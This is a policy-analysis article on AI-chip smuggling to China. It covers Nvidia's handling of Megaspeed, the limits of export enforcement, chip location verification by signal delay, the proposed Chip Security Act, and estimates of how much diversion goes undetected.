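In May 2025, during its investigation of Megaspeed, the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its records of direct and indirect sales to the company, according to the Department of Justice. In June, BIS agents and Singaporean officers visited Megaspeed and interviewed Alice Huang. The department hasn't published what they found. Given the officers' nationality, the visit presumably took place in Singapore, but Speedmatrix kept its servers in rented data centres across the border.

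Inspectors need the host country's consent, and often its help. Malaysia's trade minister, Zafrul Aziz, told the Financial Times that Washington had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips it received (Fortune, 2025). Malaysia had no obligation to enforce American rules.

BIS is also small. In 2024 it had fewer than 200 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad, one of whom, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia as well as Australia and New Zealand. It completed just over 1,500 end-use checks in the 2023 fiscal year, a record at the time, on goods ranging from machine tools to chemicals. That averages about one check every two working days for each officer abroad, although embassy staff and visiting agents share the work. BIS has since asked Congress for many more agents, so it may have more people now.

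These numbers help explain why investigators often started from a tip or a suspicious shipment. The government has caught people this way. By mid-November 2026, the Department of Justice had counted 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the current administration.

More visits wouldn't necessarily reveal who is training models on the servers. Even if the servers are real, unlike the replicas in the Super Micro case, they look the same whether the tenant is a Malaysian bank or a laboratory in Shanghai. To find out, the inspector would also have to ask for the rental contracts and usage records.

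### When did Nvidia stop selling to Megaspeed?

Nvidia cut Megaspeed off in 2025, but accounts differ on the month. The Commerce and Justice Departments say that Nvidia put the company on its no-sell list in June. *Nvidia cut off Megaspeed after resistance to AI chip inspections, Huang says* (The News International, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang also gave June when he testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026. But *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026) reports that Teter couldn't recall a June block and said he had ordered one in October. Nvidia may have imposed a limited block in June and widened it later, but this is a guess.

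Nvidia's staff had been trying to inspect Megaspeed's equipment, and Huang said Nvidia blacklisted the company because it wouldn't open some boxes (Forlini, 2026, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes*). That would be a good reason for suspicion, since a server still in its box isn't being used by a cloud customer.

Teter said Megaspeed had denied Nvidia access to its Malaysian sites. In Evans's fuller account, Nvidia's team heard that the Malaysian authorities were carrying out their own inspection and wanted the equipment left in place. If that was true, Megaspeed may have been following instructions, but the explanation would also have given it a convenient reason to keep Nvidia out.

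Nvidia was more confident in public. In October 2025, the same month as the block that Teter described, Rizzo said Nvidia employees had just visited Megaspeed and "found no evidence of diversion". On 29 October 2026, Huang said Nvidia had "counted every one" of Megaspeed's chips, according to *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). Huang's claim is hard to reconcile with a failed inspection, unless Nvidia later finished the count.

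#### Chips kept arriving

Bloomberg found that Megaspeed imported $787 million worth of Nvidia chips after the ban, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). If the ban really began in October, some of those imports may have come before it.

One likely reason is that Nvidia sells mostly to server makers, which then sell to companies like Megaspeed. Teter indicated that Nvidia may not have told those server makers it had blocked Megaspeed, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter’s Transcribed Interview* (2026), a summary by the committee's Republican majority. Nvidia also blocked Speedmatrix, but a server maker that didn't know this would have had no reason to refuse to sell to it. Each company seems to have kept its own list of blocked buyers, since Super Micro had stopped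 dealing with Megaspeed on its own initiative in February 2025.

Nvidia also didn't tell the US government that it had dropped the customer. Export rules don't generally require companies to report this, and Commerce was already investigating the customer, so the omission may have made little difference. But an agency with one officer in the region could have used a lead like a refused inspection at a particular Malaysian site.

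### Nvidia's defence

Teter told the committees that Nvidia's products have no "inherent tracking mechanism". He compared them to Dell laptops and to the Toyota pickup trucks that ended up with the militant group ISIS, since Dell and Toyota don't know where their products are either. Huang also argues that any diversion probably happens several sales after Nvidia's own.

Both points are largely right about Nvidia's own records. An invoice to Super Micro can't show who rents a server two years later. The Toyota comparison is less convincing, because a truck doesn't need a data centre. In May 2025, Huang argued that nobody would be hiding a Grace Blackwell system, which weighs nearly two tons, in a backpack, and said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" (Fortune). Machines that big should be easier to find than laptops, but much of the hardware in these cases was smaller. Hao Global's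 first order, for example, was for circuit boards that a courier could collect.

Huang has since changed his position. He told the Senate committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the export rules (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Teter said he still didn't know of any diversion by Megaspeed.

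Todd Blanche, the attorney general, said on 6 December that the Justice Department has "absolutely" no evidence that Nvidia or Huang committed a crime. ABC News' *Blanche* (2026) reports that he also said Nvidia had helped with investigations of other companies. President Trump said in November that a "pretty good investigation" had exonerated Huang. But three people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the department had never formally investigated him, according to Raw Story's *Todd Blanche cleared Nvidia CEO without ever opening formal probe into him* (2026).

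Blanche's statement is therefore weaker than an acquittal or the result of a full inquiry. It also leaves open how well Nvidia's checks worked, since a company can miss obvious warning signs without committing a crime. A criminal case would need proof of what its staff knew.

### What do lawmakers say?

Members of both parties have criticized Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang. Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, accused him of having "repeatedly lied to the American people" to justify selling chips to China. Tim Scott, the committee's Republican chairman, asked whether companies could be trusted with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). John Moolenaar, chairman of the House China committee, said Huang was not credible (Stanciuc (2026), in *Blanche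 says DOJ probes Nvidia ‘because of who they are’, not crimes*).

Huang told senators that he wasn't immediately aware of the no-sell decision, but Teter said he had informed Huang "right away". Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator, accused Huang of lying about it, and Nvidia had no immediate comment. One of the two executives may simply have misremembered. Gregory Meeks, the top Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, concluded that the executives gave the impression that nobody was in charge of export controls, a criticism that applies whichever account is right.

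A Republican senator has asked for the letters that the Commerce Department sent to Nvidia (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). The letters could matter more than the dispute over dates, because a seller that missed a warning sign in 2023 has a much better excuse than one that kept selling after the government had told it what to look for.

### Effort, incentive or information?

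Nvidia's handling of Megaspeed looks partly like a failure of effort. Nvidia could have discovered the lack of revenue and the change of owner in 2023, and passing a blocked customer's name to a handful of server makers would have taken almost no effort. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reports that Teter also indicated that in 2025 he might not have treated a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. A gap that small, less than one full rack, could be a miscount, but a company that never follows up small gaps can't tell a miscount from the first smuggled shipment.

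How carefully sellers check buyers depends on their incentives, and they earn nothing by refusing a sale. The maximum civil fine for an export violation can reach twice the value of the deal, but a sale that looks honest rarely leads to a case. A strict seller may also lose customers to a less strict one. Teter told lawmakers that detailed checks on smaller users could lead cloud companies to reject the terms of H200 sales to China, according to Evans. When Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, asked about a reported Nvidia proposal to limit some screening to purchases of $1 billion or more, Teter couldn't recall the final threshold. He knew of no Nvidia checks inside China on where the licensed H200s had gone.

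The buyers proposed changes to those terms. At the request of Kessler, the head of export controls, Teter gave Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps others the government's draft security conditions, collected their edits and presented their position to US officials. The conditions would restrict these companies' own use of the chips, though governments often consult companies about whether a rule is workable.

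Nvidia also had a personal conflict of interest. In 2025, Jensen Huang and other Nvidia executives met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer to discuss Singapore's investigation. Teter understood that they wanted him to find out what was going on, and he later asked BIS enforcement officials about the case. The officials reportedly replied that it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an open investigation. When lawmakers asked if Jensen Huang had wanted this done as a favour to Alice Huang, Teter said one "must consider the possibility".

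The effect of those contacts on the investigation is disputed. 黃 (2026), in *Megaspeed案 美轉刑事調查* ("Megaspeed case: US turns to criminal investigation"), relays a New York Times report that Commerce halted its inquiry and passed it to the Justice Department after Teter approached investigators and cited approval from senior officials. Commerce officials said those senior officials had not told anyone to share information or interfere.

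More effort and better incentives would probably have stopped some sales to Megaspeed. They might also have exposed Company-1 earlier, where people inside the seller allegedly worked against its compliance team. But checks missed tenants mostly for lack of information. Even if a diligent seller had asked Megaspeed who its customers were and got an honest answer, it would have learned only that Apex was one of them, not which Alibaba team or customer was using the chips.

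## Can tracking the chips show who is training on them?

A trusted computer can estimate roughly where a chip is by sending it a message and timing the reply, provided the chip is switched on and connected to the internet. This check could reveal that servers are in Shenzhen when the papers list Malaysia. It can't identify who is renting a chip, because a chip in Johor replies just as quickly whoever the tenant is.

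Finding the training party takes other kinds of record, and most of these don't exist yet or stay in private hands.

| Tool | Where is the chip? | Who holds it? | Who rents it? | What does it train? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signal delay | Roughly, if it is connected | No | No | No |
| Chip registry | The last address someone reported | The last owner or holder someone reported | No | No |
| Customer identification by a cloud provider | Only which provider runs it | Only which provider runs it | Yes, the direct customer | No |
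| Workload records | No | No | Perhaps, from an account name | Yes, if complete and genuine |

### How does signal delay limit distance?

The trusted computer, called a landmark server, is at a known location. It sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored in the chip, then sends back the signature. The signature confirms which chip replied, and because the number changes each time, an old reply can't be reused.

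The landmark server also measures the round-trip time. A signal in optical fibre travels at about 200,000 kilometres a second, roughly two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, and it has to go there and back:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,000 km away (200,000 km/s × 0.010 s ÷ 2). It is usually much closer than that, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

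The table applies the formula to a landmark server in central Singapore.

| Round-trip time | Maximum distance | The chip could be in | The chip can't be in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 milliseconds | 30 km | Singapore, Johor Bahru in Malaysia, or Batam in Indonesia | Kuala Lumpur |
| 4 milliseconds | 400 km | Kuala Lumpur as well | Jakarta or Bangkok |
| 10 milliseconds | 1,000 km | Jakarta as well | Bangkok or anywhere in mainland China |
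| 30 milliseconds | 3,000 km | Bangkok, Hong Kong and Shenzhen as well | Shanghai or Beijing |

A 10-millisecond reply to Singapore is therefore good evidence that a chip is not in China, since even Hainan is nearly 2,000 km away. But the fastest reply in the table leaves three countries possible. *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, puts the method's accuracy at about 20 miles (32 km) at best. That level of accuracy would not reliably show whether a server had crossed from Singapore into Johor, which is one of the questions in the Singapore investigations.

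The landmark's position also matters. A 10-millisecond reply to a landmark in Bangkok would leave part of Yunnan, in southern China, within range. Several landmarks can locate the chip more precisely, because it must be within range of all of them.

A quick reply is much stronger evidence of a chip's location than a slow one. As *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) explains, whoever runs the computer can add delay but can't make a signal arrive sooner than physics allows. A slow reply from a chip that should be in Johor might mean that it is in Shenzhen, or that the network was busy.

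Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that fast private links could make a chip seem closer than it is. This is mainly a risk for verifiers who estimate distance from typical internet delays, which are well above the physical minimum. The formula is harder to cheat. Even a radio signal, which travels through air at almost the full speed of light, could go only 1,500 km and back in 10 milliseconds, which is not far enough to reach Hainan from Singapore.

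Satellite positioning would be more precise than the delay method, but GPS signals are easier to fake. For this reason, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 paper that set out the delay method for export controls, favored it despite its lower precision.

### What have the tests shown?

Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version has worked on H100s. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports locating a rented B200 to within 79 km and a V100, a much older Nvidia chip, to within 298 km. The V100 result was worse because the nearest landmark was farther away. An error of 298 km wouldn't matter much in Singapore, but it would in Hanoi, which is less than 150 km from the Chinese border.

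The method depends on the key staying secret. Someone with physical access to a chip might extract its key, and another computer could then answer for the chip while it is somewhere else. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, tried to avoid this problem by identifying each chip from small physical differences in its hardware. They re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small tests. Nobody has yet shown that this works across tens of thousands of chips whose owners are trying to defeat it.

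Alphabet, Google's parent company, reportedly already uses something similar to guard its own AI chips against theft, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown*. Alphabet has an easier job because it runs the data centres itself, so it doesn't have to rely on another operator who might deceive it.

### Nvidia's software

Nvidia's tool is called Fleet Intelligence. The Decoder, citing Reuters, reported in December 2025 that an early version estimated a chip's location from the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it. Converge Digest (2026) reports that Nvidia made the service generally available for free in May 2026 for the Hopper (which includes the H100 and H200), Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations of chip.

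On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the tool. Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, would fit that description. Nvidia said the tool let customers prove the identity and location of their chips during BIS audits, and that it covered more than 100,000 chips. That is about a ninth of the number Washington approved for sale to China in the six months to May. Voltgrid News points out that Nvidia gave no start date and did not say what would happen to a company that refused.

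Nvidia's general counsel told Congress two days later that its products had no built-in tracking mechanism. Both statements can be true, because the owner has to install Fleet Intelligence on each server. But the new requirement will do little unless the server makers that buy most of Nvidia's chips enforce it too.

The tool is also weakest on the chips involved in most of these cases. According to Nvidia's installation guide, only Blackwell and newer chips can give Fleet Intelligence signed proof of their identity. The tool can run on H100s and H200s without that proof, so an inspector would have to trust what the owner's computer reported about them. The A100s that Janford allegedly exported are even older and aren't on Converge Digest's list.

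Part of this gap is in the software, since researchers did get H100s to answer challenges. But the hardware may also fall short. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the H100's protection against reinstalling old firmware (the chip's built-in software) as probably too weak for this purpose.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may make location checks compulsory. Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Legis1 reports that the bill would give the Commerce Department 180 days after it became law to require location verification on advanced chips before export.

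The proposal has not become law. In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) carried a report that senators would put it into their version of the annual defence bill. In mid-November they were still considering it, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026).

The bill would let companies use inspections or attestations, which are formal statements about where the chips are, instead of signal delay. A July 2025 version, the House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would have let an American company certify that all its chips were accounted for, provided it kept continuous and secure control of them. That is reasonable for a company running its own data centres, but it again relies on signed statements.

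The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Foster says Nvidia's staff told him privately that they could do the tracking. Nvidia hasn't confirmed his account, but the tracking is probably feasible, because Nvidia had built a version of the technology before the association complained.

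Another provision, which could matter almost as much, would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes this requirement in the bill as Senator Tom Cotton introduced it. Nvidia had no such general duty when it stopped selling to Megaspeed in 2025. Lawyers could still dispute whether a customer's refusal to open some boxes is credible evidence of diversion or tampering.

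### What would a chip registry add?

A central registry would list each AI chip's serial number, owner and location, and the parties to each sale would update it. No such registry exists. If one had existed in 2025, the fictional Alder Trading would have had to record its sale to Birch Leasing, a sale that might not have appeared in the US export filing.

The registry would complement the delay method. When a server is sold without leaving its rack, its signals don't change, so only a record of the sale can show who owns it now. A verifier could also use the registry to check whether a chip is where it should be. A reply from Jakarta would be suspicious if the owner had registered the chip in Johor, but hard to interpret without a registry.

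A company that lies to its suppliers could lie to a registry too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a check in which BIS picks serial numbers at random and gives the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so pulling a few out isn't a great burden. One study they cite found that about 0.45% are replaced each year.

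A small sample could reveal a large diversion. If 10% of a company's chips are missing, 30 random requests have about a 4% chance (0.9 to the power of 30) of picking only chips it still has. If only 1% are missing, that chance rises to about 74%, and BIS would need roughly 300 requests to be 95% sure of picking at least one missing chip. Staff would have to test the returned chips as well as read their labels, because the defendants in the Super Micro case allegedly used a hair dryer to tamper with labels.

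### What do cloud providers know about their customers?

The company that rents out the chips is normally the first in the chain that can name the tenant. It has the tenant's contract, payments and login records, and it knows how many chips the tenant used and for how long. The ownership checks in the November 2026 rule should link a name such as Apex to Alibaba.

These checks work less well if the tenant is itself a cloud company, as Alibaba is, because they don't reveal the tenant's own customers. A tenant can also lie, for the same reasons that buyers allegedly lied to Super Micro and Dell.

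Providers can check whether a rental fits the customer's line of business. Avellar and Grunewald rate the effectiveness of this check as low, which seems fair. It would flag a furniture shop that wanted 2,000 chips, but an AI company has an obvious reason to rent them, whoever it is really working for.

They rate audits of how much capacity providers supply to each customer somewhat higher, though such audits are new and fairly intrusive. For example, if Speedmatrix received all 17,984 H200s in the Aivres order, the chips could supply about 12.9 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the rental contracts accounted for only 10 million, the missing 2.9 million would be enough to repeat the training of DeepSeek's V3. An auditor should ask about that gap, though some of the chips might just have been idle.

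### Can records show what a chip computed?

Fleet Intelligence already collects some information about how hard chips are working. According to PC Guide, it tracks power use, memory traffic and the health of the connections between chips. Training tends to keep many chips busy together for weeks, while a service that answers users' questions is often busier by day than by night. An analyst might therefore guess from the readings that a cluster was training a model, but couldn't tell which model or for whom.

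The software that assigns work to a cluster usually keeps a log of each job, the account that submitted it and the chips it used. This log would be far more useful than tracking the chips, but the provider or tenant controls it and can edit or delete it.

Researchers have proposed records that are harder to fake. A developer could save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals during training, together with the data used in between. An inspector would rerun the training for one interval on other chips and check whether it produced nearly the same weights. A false record would have to pass this test for whichever interval the inspector chose. The inspector would also have to find out what the cluster did the rest of the time, because an honest record of one training run doesn't rule out a second, secret one.

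Developers are unlikely to hand over their weights and data willingly. Confidential computing might help. The chip would work inside a protected area that even the computer's owner can't read, and sign a statement about which program ran there. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, discusses two approaches to making such systems verifiable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed it as an open question whether protected areas could reliably attest to the data a chip was processing. Avellar and Grunewald don't include such workload records among the methods they think governments could introduce within about a year.

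Even a perfect record of the chips' computation would not show who owns the resulting weights, because a file of weights doesn't identify its owner. An investigator would still need the customer records to connect the training run to a company.

### Objections and replies

Some customers don't want an American company or government to know where their chips are. Supporters of location checks reply that the results are imprecise and that companies, not the government, would hold the data. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a more private design, in which a secure device calculates its own position and reports to the verifier only that it is in a permitted area. This design addresses much of the objection about location, but not the objection about customer and workload records, which are much more revealing.

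China's government has already raised the security objection. Its regulators summoned Nvidia in the summer of 2025 over the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market, and mentioned the American calls for tracking, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia denies that its chips contain tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, claims that the bill explicitly forbids backdoors, kill switches and spyware. The passage it quotes is weaker than a ban, saying only that the bill may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip, such as a kill switch. Foreign buyers may distrust the chips whatever the bill says, and some might turn to Chinese ones.

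Locating chips by signal delay would be relatively cheap. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that it would cost under $1 million for new firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. At the price in the failed Thai order, $12.5 million would buy about 55 servers. CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and in none did physical inspections catch more diverted chips per dollar than signal delay, according to Tavenner in *Should We Track AI Chips?*. CSET would still use inspections as a supplement, to follow up suspicious results.

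Chips already abroad are harder to track. The bill concerns chips about to be exported, and although an update could add location checks to some older chips, someone holding smuggled H100s won't install it. This problem should shrink as newer chips replace the old ones, but an H100 will be useful for years.

Chips that stay offline can't answer a challenge. A data centre can train a model without an internet connection, and someone can carry the weights out on a portable drive. The July 2025 draft from the House Rules Committee would have allowed periodic on-site audits instead of signal checks, and audits could cover places with a legitimate reason to be offline. At other sites, a missing response could be a lead if the owner had agreed to keep the chips connected, but it would not show where the chips were.

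The objection in Tech Policy Press is the most relevant to identifying who is training on the chips. A chip in Singapore could be serving an American company or a cluster run by an intermediary with Chinese ties, and its location wouldn't reveal which. The objection is correct, and better measurements won't solve the problem. But it isn't a good reason to give up on location checks, since many of the criminal cases concern servers that allegedly went to China.

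### One exported server

Suppose someone diverts the invented eight-H200 server that Alder sold to Birch to Shenzhen before it reaches Dunmore's data centre in Johor. Signal delay cannot help while the server is in a box. A physical tracker could help, and American authorities have secretly put some in shipments they thought were likely to be diverted, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), which quotes Reuters.

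Once the server is running in Shenzhen, a reply to Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A chip in Johor, which is much closer, should normally answer within a few milliseconds, so repeated slow replies would justify a visit. More likely, whoever diverted the server would keep it from answering. An inspector with a registry would then know to look for the server at Dunmore, and would find it missing.

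The inspector would have caught the diversion without learning where the server went. Alder and Birch would have to explain the diversion, and their messages and bank records might lead to a buyer in China. The tracking tools would not identify the company training on the chips.

### One rented cluster

By contrast, nobody had to move chips to China for INF Tech, the Shanghai AI developer, because it was served by a data centre in Jakarta. Indosat bought about 2,300 Blackwell chips for the data centre, and these are new enough to sign their replies to Fleet Intelligence. A landmark server in Jakarta could confirm that the chips were in or near the city, and a registry would correctly list Indosat as their owner, so neither check would flag a problem.

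The customer contract would add INF Tech's name. An investigator would need the job logs to learn whether INF Tech was training a model or running a finished one, and the training records to learn which model it was. If INF Tech had let another company use some of the chips, Indosat's contract might still name only INF Tech. The other company's name could be in INF Tech's accounts in Shanghai, but American investigators have little power to demand records there.

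## How much diversion goes undetected, and what does that mean for a limit on AI training?

Nobody has counted the AI chips that reached China without an export licence. The best-known estimate is the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s through the end of 2025, and prosecutions probably cover less than half of the total. The range is wide mostly because the estimate depends on a guess about how much diversion goes undetected.

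Some researchers want an international limit on how much computing anyone may use to train an AI model. The amount of undetected diversion matters for this policy too, because a government or company with unrecorded chips could break the limit in secret.

### Two simulations

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) that smugglers took about 140,000 chips to China in 2024. Its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand.

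The evidence was mostly reporting by six news outlets, plus 132 online listings in China that implied a stock of about 100,000 H100s. CNAS calls the listing data patchy and likely unreliable. CNAS simulated two smuggling routes. In one, shell companies buy fairly small quantities from resellers. In the other, smugglers set up working cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and send some on to China. Each run of the simulation picks a value for each unknown, such as the number of fronts, from a plausible range, and the spread of results over many runs gives the final range.

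Grunewald and Fist use their paper to argue for a larger BIS budget and for location checks on chips. Grunewald worked at IAPS, which had proposed such checks in 2024. A high estimate helps both arguments, but they published their code, so a sceptic can change the assumptions and rerun it.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been diverted by the end of 2025. News reports sometimes treat this cumulative range as a figure for 2025 alone. The central estimate is 660,000, of which 480,000 were diverted in 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that a chip's value in H100-equivalents is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of an H100, so a B200 counts as a little over two.

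Epoch AI estimated the same quantity in two ways. Its supply-end estimate started with the cases in indictments and news reports, which involved almost 300,000 H100-equivalents in total. Epoch AI lowered that figure to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then raised it to allow for undetected cases, which gave about 530,000. Its Chinese-end estimate multiplied the likely number of sellers by the likely volume of each, which gave about 700,000. Epoch AI then blended the two estimates.

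The adjustment for unnoticed cases matters most. Epoch AI's central guess is that 25% of diversion comes to light, but it allows for anything from 10% to 80%. Suppose that 150,000 of the listed H100-equivalents really reached China:

- If 80% of diversion comes to light, the true total is about 190,000.
- If 25% does, the total is 600,000.
- If only 10% does, it is 1.5 million.

That covers nearly all of Epoch AI's supply-end range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. The 25% guess draws on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Those rates are a sensible starting point, but BIS has no list of the chips abroad, whereas a tax office has returns to check.

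Epoch AI's result is consistent with CNAS's, but this is weaker support than it looks because Epoch AI based its method for the Chinese end on CNAS's model and received feedback from both CNAS authors. ChinaTalk's estimate of 452,000 H100-equivalents also started from the CNAS figure.

The disputed Megaspeed case makes up more than a third of Epoch AI's list. In late 2025, Nvidia audited Megaspeed and found about 86,000 of the 136,000 chips the company had reportedly imported, according to Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*. The other 50,000, mostly Blackwells, are equivalent to about 111,000 H100s. Nvidia later said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips after visiting more warehouses, but it has not said how many it found there. Megaspeed denies smuggling. Epoch AI allowed for between zero and 50,000 diverted Megaspeed chips.

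### Culper's 20%

Culper Research (2026) wrote in May that China drove "over 20%" of Nvidia's compute revenue in the year to January 2026. Estrada (2026) calculates that this implies at least $32 billion, since that revenue was $162.4 billion. The figure covers Chinese demand, including chips that stay in Southeast Asia and are rented to Chinese customers. Those rentals were mostly legal at the time, so the 20% is not an estimate of smuggling.

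Culper offers much less evidence for the percentage than for its claims about Megaspeed's finances, which rest on company filings and trade records. In the introduction, reproduced in Hedge Fund Alpha's *Culper Research Is Short NVIDIA Corp*, Culper cites a stock analyst's estimate that at least 25% of Nvidia's chips ultimately met Chinese demand, and a former Nvidia employee's estimate of 20% to 40% of revenue. The second estimate is an impression rather than a count, though a former employee may well know how the business works.

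Culper's figure is also hard to reconcile with the other estimates. Epoch AI's central estimate for 2025 is 280,000 physical chips. The failed Thai order in the Zheng case came to about $28,400 per chip, including the rest of the server, and at that price 280,000 chips would cost about $8 billion. Rentals would have to explain most of the remaining $24 billion in Culper's figure. Megaspeed imported $4.6 billion worth of hardware in about three years, so Culper's claim would require roughly five more companies to each import that much in a single year. Other large companies in the region rent out chips, so this isn't impossible, but Culper has not shown it.

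Culper had bet on a fall in Nvidia's share price. Its author, Christian Lamarco, has been an activist short seller since 2019 and says his work is not a public good, according to The Straits Times' *This trader raised alarm about Nvidia's China entanglements months ago* (2026). *Meet the short seller that flagged Nvidia's 'significant China problem'* (Hong, 2026) reports that the shares were down 28% from their peak by mid-November. That fall doesn't show whether the 20% figure is right, because investors were reacting to a scandal: Jensen Huang had just lost his job over his relationship with Alice Huang. When Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, the price rose about 30% in a day, according to Institutional Investor's *Does Culper Research's Christian Lamarco Have a Penchant for International Intrigue?*.

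Nvidia reported that shipments of Hopper chips to China were under 1% of its data-centre revenue in the quarter to July 2026. This doesn't refute Culper either. As Estrada points out, the figure covers one product line in one quarter, and it would leave out a chip that a Malaysian company bought and later sent to Shenzhen.

### What do trade records show?

Customs figures offer a partial check that doesn't depend on guessing how much diversion is detected. Juniewicz reports in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At $28,400 per chip, the $3.2 billion gap would be about 113,000 chips.

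Smuggling would explain the gap well. An exporter evading US controls has a reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia, but the Chinese importer has much less reason to lie, because importing them isn't an offence in China. But two countries' trade figures can also disagree without any smuggling. Importing countries often record where goods were made, while exporting countries record where they think the goods are going, so a server made in Malaysia and sold through Singapore can appear in one set of figures and not the other.

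Records of individual deals show far less diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, found 50 shipments of restricted chips, worth $13.4 million, to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million. Together these come to roughly 500 chips, about 0.1% of Epoch AI's central estimate. C4ADS counted only chips that the records explicitly mention, and it calls its results an understatement.

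### How much has reached court?

*Four Federal Cases Trace $974 Million in Nvidia Chips to China* (Faisal, 2026) gives a total for the American prosecutions that matches the sum of $510 million in the Super Micro case, $300 million for Lui, $160 million for Hao Global and $3.89 million for Janford. These figures measure different things. The Super Micro figure covers servers that allegedly went to China in about three weeks, the Hao Global figure includes exports that failed, and the Janford figure is money that arrived from China.

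The table adds up the charges more consistently and includes Singapore. The low column counts only what prosecutors specifically say reached China. The high column counts everything prosecutors have put a value on, except orders and shipments known to have failed.

| Case | Low (US$ million) | High (US$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | 510 | 2,500 |
| Earthmade Computer (Lui) | 300 | 300 |
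| Hao Global | 40 | 110 |
| ALX Solutions | 50 | 50 |
| Janford Realtor | 4 | 4 |
| Aperia companies and Li Ming | 0 | 390 |
| **Total** | **904** | **3,354** |
| **Chips at $28,400 each** | **about 32,000** | **about 118,000** |

Epoch AI reports that, under the plea deal, 1,776 of Hao Global's H100s are believed to have reached China, which comes to about $40 million at the price Hsu paid. The high figure for Hao Global is the full $160 million minus the $50 million worth that agents seized. The $50 million figure for ALX is an assumption, because prosecutors say only that it exported "tens of millions" of dollars' worth. The Singapore cases count as zero in the low column because the police haven't alleged that those servers went to China.

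Servers could be counted twice where companies traded with each other. The table leaves out the 917 servers that Superphi and NJ Global Financial allegedly got from Aperia because they are probably already included in Aperia's $250 million. It also leaves out Megaspeed's imports because nobody has charged the company.

Bloomberg has identified Company-1 as OBON, a Bangkok company that doesn't appear in the other cases, which suggests that Company-1 doesn't overlap with another buyer in the table. Prosecutors have not confirmed the identification. Culper believes that OBON and Megaspeed are affiliated, while Epoch AI treats Company-1 and Megaspeed as separate.

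The price of $28,400 per chip is a rough average; A100s cost less and B200s cost more. The universities in the C4ADS records paid about $30,000 per chip, which suggests that the average is at least roughly right.

Epoch AI's central estimate is that 466,000 physical chips were diverted through 2025, with a range from 211,000 to 1.09 million. The prosecutions cover between 7% and 25% of the central estimate, or between 3% and 56% across the whole range. Most of the diversion alleged in these prosecutions is unproven, although Hsu's and Sun's guilty pleas cover parts of two large cases.

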